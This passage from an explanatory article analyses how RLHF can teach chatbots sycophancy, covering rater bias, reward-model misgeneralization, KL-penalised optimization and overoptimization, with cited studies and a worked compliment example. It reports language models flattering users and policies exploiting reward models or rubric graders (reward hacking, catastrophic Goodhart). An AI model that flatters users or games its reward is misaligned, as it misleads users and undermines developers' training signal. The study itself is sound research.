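Other raters may have no opinion at all. In PRISM, a public dataset of chatbot ratings, Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in which someone had rated exactly the same prompt and answer twice, with scores at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. They judged that the content gave no basis for a stable preference in 25 cases. One person rated an ordinary exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The 44 cases were selected for inconsistency, so they don't show how common the problem is, but they suggest that asking for a preference about a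 single polite phrase can produce a score that reflects little real preference.

Whether disagreement makes a label wrong depends on whose standard the labels should record. Ouyang and colleagues wrote of InstructGPT that "we are aligning to our preferences", and *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) describes raters in this approach as an extension of the designers. OpenAI chose raters partly by how often they agreed with the researchers, with a soft cut-off at 75%. On this view, a rater who prefers responses with compliments is mistaken if the researchers consider compliments a flaw.

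If the labels are instead supposed to represent the public, that rater's vote is as good as anyone else's. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) cites earlier findings that majority voting can under-represent some demographic groups, and warns that even methods designed for diverse preferences can select one answer where several were acceptable. If 60% of people dislike the compliment and 40% like it, labels that lead a chatbot never to use it work well for the majority, but users among the other 40% may find the chatbot curt.

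### Biases that most raters share

Raters can also agree with each other and still reward a flaw. *Bridging the Gap* (2023), a survey of human feedback for text generation, notes that all the annotators of an example may be mistaken. This can happen even when they see the flaw, since a rater may notice that a response compliments them and reward it because they enjoy the compliment.

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues looked for such a bias in the helpfulness data from Anthropic's 2022 project. They sampled 15,000 pairs of answers and had GPT-4 compare the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more empathetic or closer to the user's views. They then fitted a Bayesian logistic regression, which estimates how much each feature changes the probability that raters prefer an answer when the other features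 stay the same. The regression correctly predicted 71.3% of labels on pairs it hadn't seen, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model.

Matching the user's beliefs and biases was consistently among the strongest predictors of which response people preferred, though not always the top one. Truthfulness also made a response more likely to be preferred. No single feature changed that probability by more than about six percentage points. If agreeing with the user had that full effect, raising a response's chance of winning from 50% to 56%, the reward gap for sycophancy would be −0.24. This bias is small, but it favors sycophancy, and policy optimization can magnify it.

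However, agreeing with a user is a flaw only when the user is wrong, and the regression doesn't separate the two cases. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) tried to separate them in *From Preference Data to Personalization*. They used an AI grader to rate each answer on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation, and to judge whether the user's claim was valid. On a test set of 299 answers, the grader's judgment of whether agreement was inappropriate matched the majority judgment of three researchers 92% of the time.

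In the Anthropic data, the preferred answer was the more agreeable one in 35.5% of pairs and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, a margin of 10.6 points, and the remaining pairs were ties. The margin was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on pairs of answers, and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, which collects judgments from people in five countries. Much of the preference for agreement came from cases where agreement was reasonable. For valid factual claims, the margin was about 14 points in both the Anthropic data and Chatbot Arena.

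When users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, raters favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and 3.4 points in the Anthropic data. In Community Alignment, they favoured the less agreeable answer by 2.3 points. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that their evidence weakens the simple explanation that human feedback teaches flattery because people generally prefer agreement. They suggest that the collection method matters, since an Arena voter picks a personal favourite while a Community Alignment rater may think more explicitly about values.

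The two studies therefore support only the claim that raters in some datasets prefer agreement, even with claims they ought to resist. This preference isn't universal. Neither study measures opening compliments separately, and a person might like having their opinion confirmed but still find "What a wonderful question!" tiresome.

Sharma and colleagues also tested raters directly, using prompts based on 266 misconceptions. Five crowdworkers compared a truthful explanation with an answer that convincingly agreed with the user. They usually preferred the truth, but less reliably as the misconceptions became harder. The workers had no internet access, and the researchers had picked the most persuasive of 4,096 sampled answers for each misconception, so the hardest cases are poor examples of easily visible flaws. The workers were also not the users who held the misconceptions, whereas raters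 in the Anthropic project wrote the messages themselves, so any flattery was addressed to them.

Another shared bias concerns tone. Hosking and colleagues instructed language models to answer either "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively" or cautiously and uncertainly, and hid these instructions from the raters. One group rated the overall quality of 1,500 answers, another marked specific errors, and a third rated how assertive the answers were. The researchers themselves checked 300 examples for each type of error to estimate the true error rates.

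Crowdworkers tended to miss factual errors, especially when the answer was assertive. They marked more factual errors in cautious answers than in answers with the models' normal tone, although the researchers' own checks found fewer. Overall quality and assertiveness had a correlation of 0.68, which could mean that an assertive tone raises scores or that good answers sound more assertive. The error judgments are stronger evidence because the researchers could compare them with their own checks. An obviously overconfident tone might therefore earn a reward partly because it makes factual errors harder to notice.

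### Raters under strain

Raters' working conditions may be another source of shared bias. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that prolonged stress might lead raters to favour answers that offer immediate and unconditional emotional validation. If many raters work for the same vendor and read the same distressing material, their preferences could shift together.

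Let p0 be the probability that an unaffected rater prefers a given answer, f the fraction of labels from affected raters, and d the change in probability when a rater is affected. The observed preference is

p0 + f · d

With illustrative values of 20% for f and 15 percentage points for d, the preference shifts by 3 points. A 50% preference becomes 53%, which changes the reward difference by about 0.12. Collecting more labels does not reduce this shift. If 5% of raters would normally choose the flattering egg answer, a 3-point shift raises this to 8% and cuts the reward gap from 2.94 to 2.44. On a more personal prompt where 48% would choose flattery, the same shift raises this to 51%, a small majority.

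Correlation between raters has a separate effect. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk use the Kish design effect, a standard formula from survey statistics:

1 + (n − 1) · c

Here n is the number of raters in each cluster and c is the correlation between raters in the same cluster. With 200 raters per cluster and a correlation of 0.1, the result is 20.9, so 1,000 raters give only as much information as about 48 independent ones. The correlation makes the developer's estimates less certain than the number of raters would suggest, but it doesn't enlarge the average shift.

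The proposal is a framework and contains no rater data. Most of the evidence it cites on psychological strain comes from content moderation, and Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk acknowledge that direct evidence from preference ranking is limited. Their planned pilot would use 200 prompts to measure emotional style in three versions of the open model Tülu 3 8B. It would test whether the measurements are reliable, but couldn't show whether the raters' state caused any of the styles measured. To test that directly, companies would have to check their own records to see whether raters prefer validating answers more often as their exposure to disturbing content increases.

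### More raters, clearer instructions and separate scores

Having several people label each pair works well against random slips. In the running example with 16% noise, a single rater votes against the compliment 80.6% of the time, and the majority of five independent raters does so 94.7% of the time. Using the majority label raises the reward gap from 1.42 to 2.87.

Voting amplifies a bias that raters share. If 60% of them enjoy the compliment, the majority of five favours it about 68% of the time, and the gap widens from −0.41 to −0.77. The same effect makes genuine disagreement look like consensus.

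Extra raters also cost money that could have gone towards covering more prompts. A budget of 30,000 labels allows one comparison on each of 30,000 prompts, or five on each of 6,000. Eulogy requests make up one conversation in 100,000, so the chance of missing them entirely is 74% with 30,000 prompts and 94% with 6,000.

Clearer instructions can define "helpful" and tell raters how to trade one quality against another, but these choices can themselves cause labels to favour a flaw. Ouyang and colleagues had raters put helpfulness to the user first when labelling training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. A rater who followed the training instructions correctly could therefore choose an answer that the evaluation instructions would have ruled out. Casper and colleagues note that asking raters to pick text that satisfies certain constraints can also lead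 them to prefer evasive answers.

Developers also can't write an instruction against compliments until someone notices the compliments. Even then, raters may not follow it, as the broken web links show. Where people disagree about taste, an instruction makes the labels more uniform by imposing the developer's view. That may be the right decision for a product, but the labels then no longer measure the raters' own preferences.

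Scoring each attribute separately is a more direct remedy when raters notice a flaw but care more about something else. A rater can then record that the flattering egg answer has the better boiling times and the worse style. *Safe RLHF* (2023) compared separate judgments with a single overall preference. Crowdworkers agreed with each other 61.65% of the time on the overall preference, 69.00% on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety. They also agreed more often with the researchers when they judged helpfulness and safety separately.

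People don't keep attributes completely separate, though. When Hosking and colleagues planted answers to the wrong prompt, raters correctly marked them as irrelevant, but also as less factual and more self-contradictory, even though they had instructions to judge facts independently of the prompt. The researchers suspect that a bad first impression affected the other judgments. A friendly opening could similarly lead raters to judge an answer as more accurate.

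A yes-or-no question about whether a response opens with praise depends less on raters' impressions than a score for tone does, because raters can agree that a compliment is there whether or not they like it. But the answer records only whether the compliment is there, so the developer still has to decide how many points to deduct for it. If most raters enjoy compliments, their overall preferences will support deducting none.

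## How a reward model draws the wrong lesson from correct labels

Through reward-model misgeneralization, a reward model can score flattery too highly even when every label names the answer the rater would choose on careful reflection. The better answer in a pair usually differs from the worse one in several ways. It may be more accurate, but also longer, warmer or better formatted. All of these features help predict which answer won, so training can raise the score for any of them. The reward model may later score a warm answer with the wrong boiling times above a plain answer with the right ones.

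### Two features that rise together

Say every answer has an accuracy and a warmth between 0 and 3, and the reward model is a weighted sum:

r = a · accuracy + w · warmth

Raters care about accuracy and find gushing slightly annoying, so they give accuracy a weight of a = 3 and gushing a weight of w = −1. They label four pairs, and the table compares their weights with a = 1 and w = 1.

| Prompt | Winner (accuracy, warmth) | Loser (accuracy, warmth) | Winner's lead if a = 3, w = −1 | Winner's lead if a = 1, w = 1 |
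|---|---|---|---|---|
| How long should I boil an egg? | 3, 2 | 2, 1 | 2 | 2 |
| How do I get wine out of a carpet? | 3, 3 | 1, 1 | 4 | 4 |
| When should I plant tulips? | 2, 1 | 1, 0 | 2 | 2 |
| How many grams are in a cup of flour? | 3, 3 | 0, 0 | 6 | 6 |

Both sets of weights give every winner the same lead, so they fit the labels equally well. But they rank a new pair differently when a plain answer has accuracy 3 and warmth 0 and a gushing one has accuracy 1 and warmth 3. The raters' weights score the plain answer 9 and the gushing one 0. Equal weights score them 3 and 4, so the reward model gives the worse answer a 73% chance of winning.

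Liu and colleagues note that fitting a weighted-sum reward to comparisons amounts to logistic regression on the differences between the two answers' features. In all four pairs, the winner's lead in warmth equals its lead in accuracy, so the labels contain information about the sum of the two weights, a + w, but not about how to divide it between them.

The training method then determines how the credit is divided between the two weights. Each label changes a in proportion to the accuracy difference and w in proportion to the warmth difference. These differences are equal here, so each label changes both weights by the same amount. If both start at zero, they stay equal, and the reward model ends up valuing a point of warmth as much as a point of accuracy. If w starts 1 higher than a, it stays 1 higher. More labels of the same kind won't change this, but a label on the new pair would. Equal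 weights give the plain answer only a 27% chance of being chosen, while the raters' own weights make that choice almost certain.

Real features are only partly correlated, so a large enough dataset can separate their effects. In ordinary linear regression, a correlation of ρ between two predictors multiplies the variance of each estimated weight by 1/(1 − ρ²). At a correlation of 0.9, that factor is about 5.3, so a developer would need roughly five times as many comparisons to estimate the warmth weight as precisely as if the features were uncorrelated. Logistic regression behaves similarly.

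Extra data doesn't help if the reward model can't detect what the raters cared about. Checking a boiling time takes knowledge, while a compliment in the first line is easy to detect. Suppose a reward model can't distinguish correct times from incorrect ones. Every pair contains one flattering answer and one plain one, and the raters always choose the accurate answer, which is the flattering one in 70% of pairs. The compliment is then the only usable clue, and its best-fitting weight is ln(0.70/0.30), or about 0.85. More labels would only make the estimate of this weight more precise, even though the raters never rewarded flattery.

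In the running example, random label errors had reduced the reward gap against "What a wonderful question!" to 1.42. If the reward model also overrates warmth by 2 points, the gap becomes

1.42 − 2 = −0.58

and the plain answer's predicted chance of winning falls from 81% to 36%. Training now encourages the compliment. The label errors share the blame, because with clean labels the gap would have fallen from 2.94 to 0.94 and stayed on the right side of zero.

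### Length as an early case

*A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) traced most of RLHF's tendency to make answers longer to the reward model. Researchers had noticed this tendency for years and had mostly dismissed it as a side effect of the optimization algorithm. The paper used three datasets: WebGPT, with human judgments of long answers to open questions; Stack, with technical answers ranked by upvotes; and RLCD, with automatically generated preferences.

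The labels favoured length only slightly. Always choosing the longer answer would have matched the label 55.7% of the time on WebGPT, 59.6% on Stack and 63.1% on RLCD. But when the trained reward models scored eight answers to the same prompt, score and length had average correlations of 0.72, 0.55 and 0.67 respectively. Singhal and colleagues also tracked the reward models' confidence on each training pair. Confidence stayed near zero on most pairs, which means the models had learned little from them. When a model was confident, it usually favoured the longer answer, and it nearly always did so when it was confident but disagreed with the label.

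To see how much the learned reward added, the researchers replaced it with a formula that rewarded only reaching a target length. The resulting policy beat the fine-tuned model in 56% of comparisons on WebGPT, 59% on Stack and 64% on RLCD. The policy trained on the real reward model beat it in 58%, 58% and 63%, respectively.

AI annotators made these comparisons and may have favoured length themselves. That can't be the whole explanation, because picking the longest of eight answers from the fine-tuned model won only 48% of comparisons on WebGPT and 52% on RLCD. The experiments used 7-billion-parameter models that are now several generations old, so the exact figures are a poor guide to current systems.

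### When a preference for style is a mistake

A longer answer often contains more useful information, and many people like lists. A reward model that gives higher scores to long or list-formatted answers may have learned what raters wanted. Singhal and colleagues acknowledge that length can be a legitimate goal. To establish misgeneralization, a study has to show that the reward model's scores depart from human judgment, ideally on pairs of answers that differ in only one feature.

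*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) ran this test for five features: length, list structure, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. For each pair, GPT-4o rewrote an answer to add the feature, then rewrote the result to remove it. Using GPT-4o rewrites for both versions helps to cancel any accidental changes the model made. Three people judged each of the 100 pairs per feature. The paper compared their majority verdict with the scores of four open reward models, all trained on the Skywork preference collection.

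The reward models scored the list version higher in 89.5% of pairs. This was their strongest preference, but people chose the list version about as often, and the reward models disagreed with the human majority on only 12.6% of pairs, the lowest rate for any feature. They scored the jargon-heavy version higher in 47.5% of pairs, which is close to an even split, but people preferred it in only 20.9%. They scored the longer version higher in 60.1% of pairs, while people preferred it in 33.7%.

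The reward models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs averaged over all five features, and on more than half of the pairs for jargon and for vagueness. Two judges who chose independently, favouring jargon at the rates above, would disagree on about 49% of pairs, so the reward models predicted people's preferences about jargon no better than chance.

This may have come from the training data. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 of the Skywork pairs and found that when only one answer contained jargon, raters had preferred it 54.4% of the time, even though people rejected jargon in most of the matched pairs. Plausibly, jargon in ordinary answers tends to accompany expertise, and raters were rewarding the expertise.

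The difference may have other explanations. The researchers point out that annotators may notice a feature more when it is isolated than when it appears in ordinary data. Different people judged the matched pairs and produced the training labels, so some of the difference may come from differences between the two groups. Human judgments were also noisy. Among pairs with a clear majority, between 72% and 86% of individual judgments agreed with it, depending on the feature.

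For sycophancy, the evidence is weaker than the running example might suggest. The added text included lines such as "You're absolutely right to ask about exercise!", which is close to the egg compliment. The reward models favoured the sycophantic version slightly less often than people did, so they didn't overrate agreeableness overall. They still disagreed with the majority on 40.6% of pairs, which means they often misjudged which agreeable answers people would like. The 2-point error in the running example therefore illustrates the mechanism, but these four reward models didn't show it for warmth. They did make this kind of error with jargon, length and vagueness, all of which an ordinary reader can spot.

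### Why benchmark accuracy can miss the error

Developers usually check a reward model by counting how often it scores the better answer higher on a test set. A large error on one feature may barely change that count. Suppose one reward model ranks 900 of 1,000 test pairs correctly, and a second is identical except for the warmth error, which makes it overrate compliments by 2 points. In 50 of the pairs, only the worse answer has a compliment. The first model scores the better answer higher by less than 2 points in 25 of these, so the second model gets those 25 wrong. In another 100 pairs, only the better answer has a compliment. The first model gets 20 of these wrong by less than 2 points, and the second gets them right. Accuracy is 90% for the first model and 89.5% for the second, even though the second favours flattery whenever two answers are otherwise equal.

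The more often good answers in a test set are also warm, the higher a reward model that favors warm answers will score. Any shortcut the model learned from its training data will therefore tend to raise its score on a test set drawn from the same source.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder test built from 1,865 prompts, most of them previously unused questions from real users. For most prompts, the reward model has to pick the one good answer out of four, so guessing scores 25%. The final score is a plain average over six areas. The reward model with the highest average in the paper, 84.1, scored only 66.3 on precise instructions such as "Answer without the letter u". Skywork's 27-billion-parameter Gemma model, which Bharadwaj and colleagues also tested, averaged 75.3 and scored 37.5 on precise instructions. A reward model can therefore have a respectable average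 and still often miss flaws that anyone could spot.

The benchmark's Ties area is related to the problem of irrelevant features. It uses questions with several equally good answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow", and tests whether the score differences between correct answers are smaller than the difference between correct and incorrect ones. None of the benchmark's six areas isolates the effect of compliments. RM-Bench, which *Sailing by the Stars* (2025) describes in a survey of reward models, tests both robustness to style and sensitivity to small changes in content.

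A reward model's accuracy is also an unreliable guide to how well the policy performs after RLHF. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that among top reward models, higher scores on the original RewardBench correlated with worse results after RLHF. RewardBench 2 scores are a better predictor when the reward model only has to choose the best of 16 finished answers. Across 113 reward models, the scores had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of the chosen answers. But in full reinforcement learning, reward models with scores anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 gave similar results, and some high scorers did badly because they came from a different base model than the policy. The RewardBench 2 paper concludes that benchmark accuracy is necessary for good RLHF but not sufficient.

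### Preferences inherited from pretraining

In the two-feature example, the labels never changed the initial difference between the weights. Real reward models start from a pretrained language model, so they also begin with something like those initial weights.

Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, tested whether reward models keep traces of the language models they are built from. They studied ten leading reward models, some based on Google's Gemma and others on Meta's Llama. They asked questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had each model score every token in its vocabulary as an answer. In earlier work, they had noticed that a Gemma-based model scored versions of "Love" highest and a Llama-based one scored versions of "Freedom" highest, although the same developer had trained both on the same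 preference data. Across 54 variants of the prompt, the new study found that Gemma-based models tended to rank words about relationships higher, while Llama-based models tended to favor words about individual achievement. The underlying language models showed the same difference before any reward training.

The researchers then trained their own reward models on both base models with identical data and settings. With 77,000 preference pairs, the difference between the two was widest at the start and stopped narrowing about a third of the way through training. With a separate dataset, roughly 100,000 pairs removed most of the difference. A reward model trained on a third base model, Qwen, still differed from both after 100,000 pairs. Another developer's two reward models differed strikingly after more than 630,000 pairs, though their training method deliberately preserved some of the base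 model's behaviour.

This study shows that labels aren't the only source of a reward model's scores. If two reward models trained on identical labels rank the same answers differently, at least one is using something the labels didn't supply. The study has no human raters, so it can't show which model is closer to human judgment. Most tests used one-word answers, and the values in question are broader than a preference for compliments. But a base model that starts out scoring friendly language highly could pass that on to the reward model in the same way, particularly if few labels contradict it.

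### AI graders and rubrics

AI graders don't have to infer a score from a limited set of human comparisons, but they have learned associations of their own.

Bharadwaj and colleagues had three commercial models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, grade their matched pairs. The models chose the sycophantic version in roughly 75% to 85% of pairs, while people chose it about half the time. They did worse on sycophancy than the trained reward models, and they also favoured long and vague answers more often than people did. All three models are from 2024 or early 2025, and later ones may behave differently.

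*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes an AI grader's score as a sum:

score = true quality + bias + noise

The bias term covers habits such as favouring verbose or sycophantic answers. If two egg answers are equally good, true quality cancels out and the average reward gap depends only on the bias. A rubric gives the grader specific questions to answer, which leaves less room for bias. It can still fail if the grader answers a question wrongly or the rubric omits a relevant one.

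*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* separates these two causes by comparing graders with a panel of three stronger models. GPT-4o-mini gave credit that the panel would have refused on 10.3% of criteria for medical prompts and 19.8% for science prompts. For the larger GPT-OSS-120B, the rates were 4.8% and 5.5%. The weak and strong graders made similar kinds of mistakes. In about a third of cases, the criterion had several parts and the answer met only some of them. For example, a grader might give full credit for "gives soft-yolk and hard-yolk times" to an answer with only one time. In other cases, the grader credited something the answer only implied, or accepted text on the right topic that didn't make the required point.

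A better grader doesn't fix an incomplete rubric. After training with the stronger grader, judges with the rubric preferred the new policy, but judges without it preferred the model from before training. The new policy's answers were more complete but less concise, less relevant and less factually correct. The researchers link this to rubrics that mostly reward including information, which encourages the policy to add more.

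This evidence is indirect, because the judges in both comparisons were AI models. The panel's members agreed with human graders about as well as human graders agree with one another, but they could still share a bias. On the present evidence, rubrics move the problem to the grader and the list of criteria. For visible flaws this can be an improvement, because a developer can read a rubric, notice that nothing in it discourages compliments, and add a line, but can't read a reward model's billions of parameters in the same way.

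### Remedies and their limits

Bharadwaj and colleagues tried to correct their reward models with 500 to 1,000 extra training pairs per unwanted feature. They took existing pairs in which neither answer had the feature, used GPT-4o to add it to the losing answer, and kept the original winner. This breaks the association between the feature and winning.

Average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, mostly because of vagueness and jargon. Disagreement fell by 22.7 points on vagueness (95% confidence interval 9.4 to 36.0) and by 17.0 points on jargon (2.9 to 31.1). It fell by 3.4 points on length, well within the margin of error. It rose by 4.7 points on structure and 3.8 points on sycophancy, also within the margin of error.

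In a combined version with 500 pairs each for length, jargon and vagueness, the reward models' preference for jargon fell from 47.5% to just over 23%, close to the human 20.9%. Scores on the original RewardBench fell by only about 0.9%, which suggests few side effects but also means that the benchmark scores had barely reflected the mistake.

The rise for structure and sycophancy suggests a weakness in the method. Every added pair counts the feature as a flaw, though no person judged the pair. Where the reward model already rewarded the feature no more than people did, the new data made it reward the feature too little. The altered answer had also lost before GPT-4o changed it, so its second loss doesn't show what people think of the change.

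Another option is to balance the data, as Singhal and colleagues did by discarding pairs until the longer answer won as often as the shorter one, by similar margins. On Stack, this removed the correlation between score and length but cut the reward model's accuracy from 70% to 61.9%. The final policy still wrote shorter answers and won 57% of comparisons with the ordinary RLHF policy. On WebGPT, accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely above guessing. On RLCD, the correlation was still 0.62 after balancing, so the reward model relied on length even when long and short answers won equally often in its training data.

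Pairing a losing answer to the right prompt with a winning answer to some other prompt, and labelling the on-topic answer as better, gave more consistent results at the reward-model stage. Accuracy stayed the same or rose slightly on all three datasets, and the correlations with length fell to between 0.35 and 0.43. But the resulting policies did not always improve on ordinary RLHF, winning 58% of comparisons with it on Stack, 49% on WebGPT and 44% on RLCD. Subtracting points for length was less successful. Training failed on two datasets, and on the third the policy's answers became shorter but won only 44% of comparisons.

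*Rubric Dropout* (2026) proposes removing a random part of each rubric at every training step, so that the policy can't keep exploiting the same criteria. Dropping 30% to 50% of the criteria worked best in medical and science tests. However, the method can't supply a criterion that the original rubric lacks.

*RubricArmor* (2026) lists reward-model ensembles, which combine the scores of several reward models, among the common remedies for overoptimization. The combined score can be, for example, the average or the lowest one. Ensembles work well against mistakes that differ from model to model. But suppose all five reward models in an ensemble overrate the egg compliment, by 2.4, 2.3, 2.1, 1.7 and 1.5 points, and agree about everything else. Their average error is still 2 points, so the reward gap stays at −0.58. Using the lowest score for each answer reduces the error to 1.5 and the gap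 to −0.08, which still slightly favours the compliment.

Reward models trained on the same pairs are likely to share errors like this. Building them on different base models might help with preferences that come from pretraining, since Christian and colleagues found that these preferences vary between model families. But if the answers raters preferred were also the warm ones throughout the training data, that data would push every model in the ensemble toward overrating warmth.

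## How policy optimization keeps or magnifies a flaw

The labels and the reward model fix the reward gap for "What a wonderful question!" before reinforcement learning starts. After policy optimization, the share of answers that open with the compliment depends on that gap, on how often the fine-tuned model already used the compliment, and on b, the weight of the KL penalty.

### From reward gap to flaw rate

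For a single prompt, the training objective is

Σ π(y) · r(y) − b · Σ π(y) · log(π(y) / π_ref(y))

where both sums run over all possible answers y. To find the policy that maximizes it, multiply each answer's reference probability by exp(r(y)/b), then divide by the total, Z, so that the probabilities add up to 1:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y) / b) / Z

Rearranging gives r(y) = b · log(π*(y) / π_ref(y)) + b · log Z. Substituting this into the objective turns it into

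b · log Z − b · KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term doesn't depend on the policy. KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the best policy is π* itself. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, note that PPO approximates this optimum when training runs nearly to convergence and the network is flexible enough.

Now compare two egg answers that differ only in the compliment. Dividing one probability by the other removes Z:

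odds of the compliment after training = odds before training · exp(−gap / b)

The table applies this to the running example with b = 0.5. One column is for a fine-tuned model that opened half its answers with the compliment, and the other is for one that opened 99% of them that way.

| Labels and reward model | Reward gap | Final rate from 50% | Final rate from 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful labels, accurate reward model | 2.94 | 0.3% | 22% |
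| Noisy labels, accurate reward model | 1.42 | 5.5% | 85% |
| Careful labels, reward model overrates warmth | 0.94 | 13% | 94% |
| Noisy labels, reward model overrates warmth | −0.58 | 76% | 99.7% |

The last column shows that optimization can leave an inherited flaw in place. With a gap of 1.42, the raters disliked the compliment and the reward model scored it lower, yet 85% of answers still open with it after perfect optimization. This is because the KL penalty discourages departures from the fine-tuned model, which is where the flaw came from. To get the rate below 1%, the developer would have to lower b to about 0.15. With a gap of zero, the rate would stay at 99% for any b.

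Lowering b also strengthens the effect of scoring errors. At b = 0.15, a gap of −0.58 raises the share of answers with the compliment from 50% to 98%. Even a slight bias can become large this way. For agreeing with users, the largest gap that Sharma and colleagues' results would allow is −0.24, which corresponds to raters choosing agreement 56% of the time. If the fine-tuned model agrees with users half the time, the final policy agrees 56% of the time at b = 1, 62% at b = 0.5, and 92% at b = 0.1.

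The formula treats each prompt separately, but a real policy uses the same network for every prompt, so a behavior that earns reward on one kind of prompt may spread to others.

### Overoptimization

In the running example, the reward model always overrates warmth by 2 points. In practice, optimization can also push the policy towards unusual answers, where the reward model makes larger errors. Overoptimization begins when true quality starts to fall while the reward model's score keeps rising.

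Gao, Schulman and Hilton made the classic measurements in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Collecting enough human judgments would have been expensive, so they replaced the raters with a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always preferring the one it scored higher. The researchers used 90,000 of the pairs to train "proxy" reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimized policies against a proxy and used the gold model to measure whether the answers had really improved.

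They compared reinforcement learning with best-of-n sampling, in which the model generates n answers and the one the reward model scores highest is selected. Best-of-n doesn't change the model, but the distribution of selected answers differs from the model's ordinary distribution, with a KL divergence of log n − (n − 1)/n. For n = 1,000, this is about 6 nats, using natural logarithms.

Gao and colleagues expressed the gold score in terms of d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. These curves fitted their results:

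- Best-of-n: d · (α − β · d)
- Reinforcement learning: d · (α − β · log d)

The constant α describes the early gains from optimization, and β describes how quickly the proxy's errors reduce them. For example, if α = 1 and β = 0.2, the best-of-n gold score peaks at 1.25 when d = 2.5. By d = 5 it is back to zero, so the selected answers are no better than unselected ones. In reinforcement learning the loss grows with log d, and both the improvement and the decline take more KL divergence than in best-of-n. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, then tested it successfully up to n = 60,000.

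Larger proxies had a smaller β, so optimization could go further before it became harmful. More data generally helped too, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did barely better than guessing. Policy size mattered less. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimization than one with 1.2 billion because it started out better, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

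Gao and colleagues suggest two main reasons why the proxy score and the gold score diverge. The first is that choosing high-scoring answers partly selects for random error. If half the variation in proxy scores is error, the choice yields only about half the improvement the score indicates. This alone would slow the gains but never reverse them. The second reason, to which they attribute most of the reversal, is that optimization produces answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. For instance, if longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model may keep rewarding length past the point where it helps. In other experiments with InstructGPT, the researchers had seen optimized policies write very long answers when short ones would have been better, a flaw any reader could spot.

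These experiments are now dated, and they used GPT-3 models with artificial labels. The gold model defines true quality, so the setup also leaves out flaws that human raters reward by mistake. Gao and colleagues list this as the main limitation.

Later researchers have continued to use the gold-and-proxy method. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) used it to study ensembles, on the grounds that developers can't always afford a larger reward model.

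Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose that the best achievable improvement grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model and K is the limit on KL divergence. Once K exceeds about log M, loosening the limit further brings no benefit and risks overoptimization. If the improvement were exactly proportional to √log M, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would increase it by only about 40%.

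They derived the rule from a simplified model in which the true rewards of different answers are independent draws from a normal distribution. To test it, they used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They sampled 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts and recorded the highest gold score that best-of-n could reach with each amount of training data. For the smallest proxy with noiseless labels, √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in these peak scores, compared with 80.3% for √M. But log M explained 99.0%, so this result doesn't distinguish √log M from log M. With the larger proxies and noiseless labels, √log M fit significantly better than log M.

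The experiments support the broader finding that extra comparisons bring diminishing returns. They used no human labels, and the researchers selected or reweighted answers from a fixed model instead of training a policy.

### Where the KL penalty fails

In Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning experiments, the KL penalty had much the same effect as stopping training early. Policies at the same KL divergence had about the same gold score with or without the penalty. The researchers warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

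The penalty also does little to prevent a flaw that the reference model already shows often. In the running example, raising the rate of compliments from 50% to 76% uses only 0.14 nats of KL divergence, and raising it to 100% uses 0.69. If a developer allows 6 nats, that is enough for eight independent habits to each rise from 50% to 100%.

The penalty is larger for new habits. If the fine-tuned model used the compliment in only 1% of answers, always using it would require a KL divergence of 4.6 nats. At b = 0.5, a gap of −0.58 would then raise the rate only to about 3%. The penalty therefore protects better against unfamiliar behaviour than against bad habits from fine-tuning.

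*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that the KL penalty can fail completely when reward errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme errors are not very rare. For example, if the chance that an answer's score exceeds t is 1/t², only one answer in a million scores above 1,000. A policy that gives such an answer 1% of the time raises its average score by about 10 points, while its KL divergence from the original model is less than 0.1 nats. If one in 100,000 of its answers instead scores above 1,000,000, the average rises by the same amount with a divergence of less than 0.001 nats. If the high scores are pure error, the average reward can grow without limit while the answers become no more useful. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

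With light-tailed errors, extreme scores are so rare that a policy needs a large KL divergence to produce them. If the errors are also independent of true quality, and quality has no upper limit, the optimal policy's true quality grows without limit as the KL penalty weight b approaches zero.

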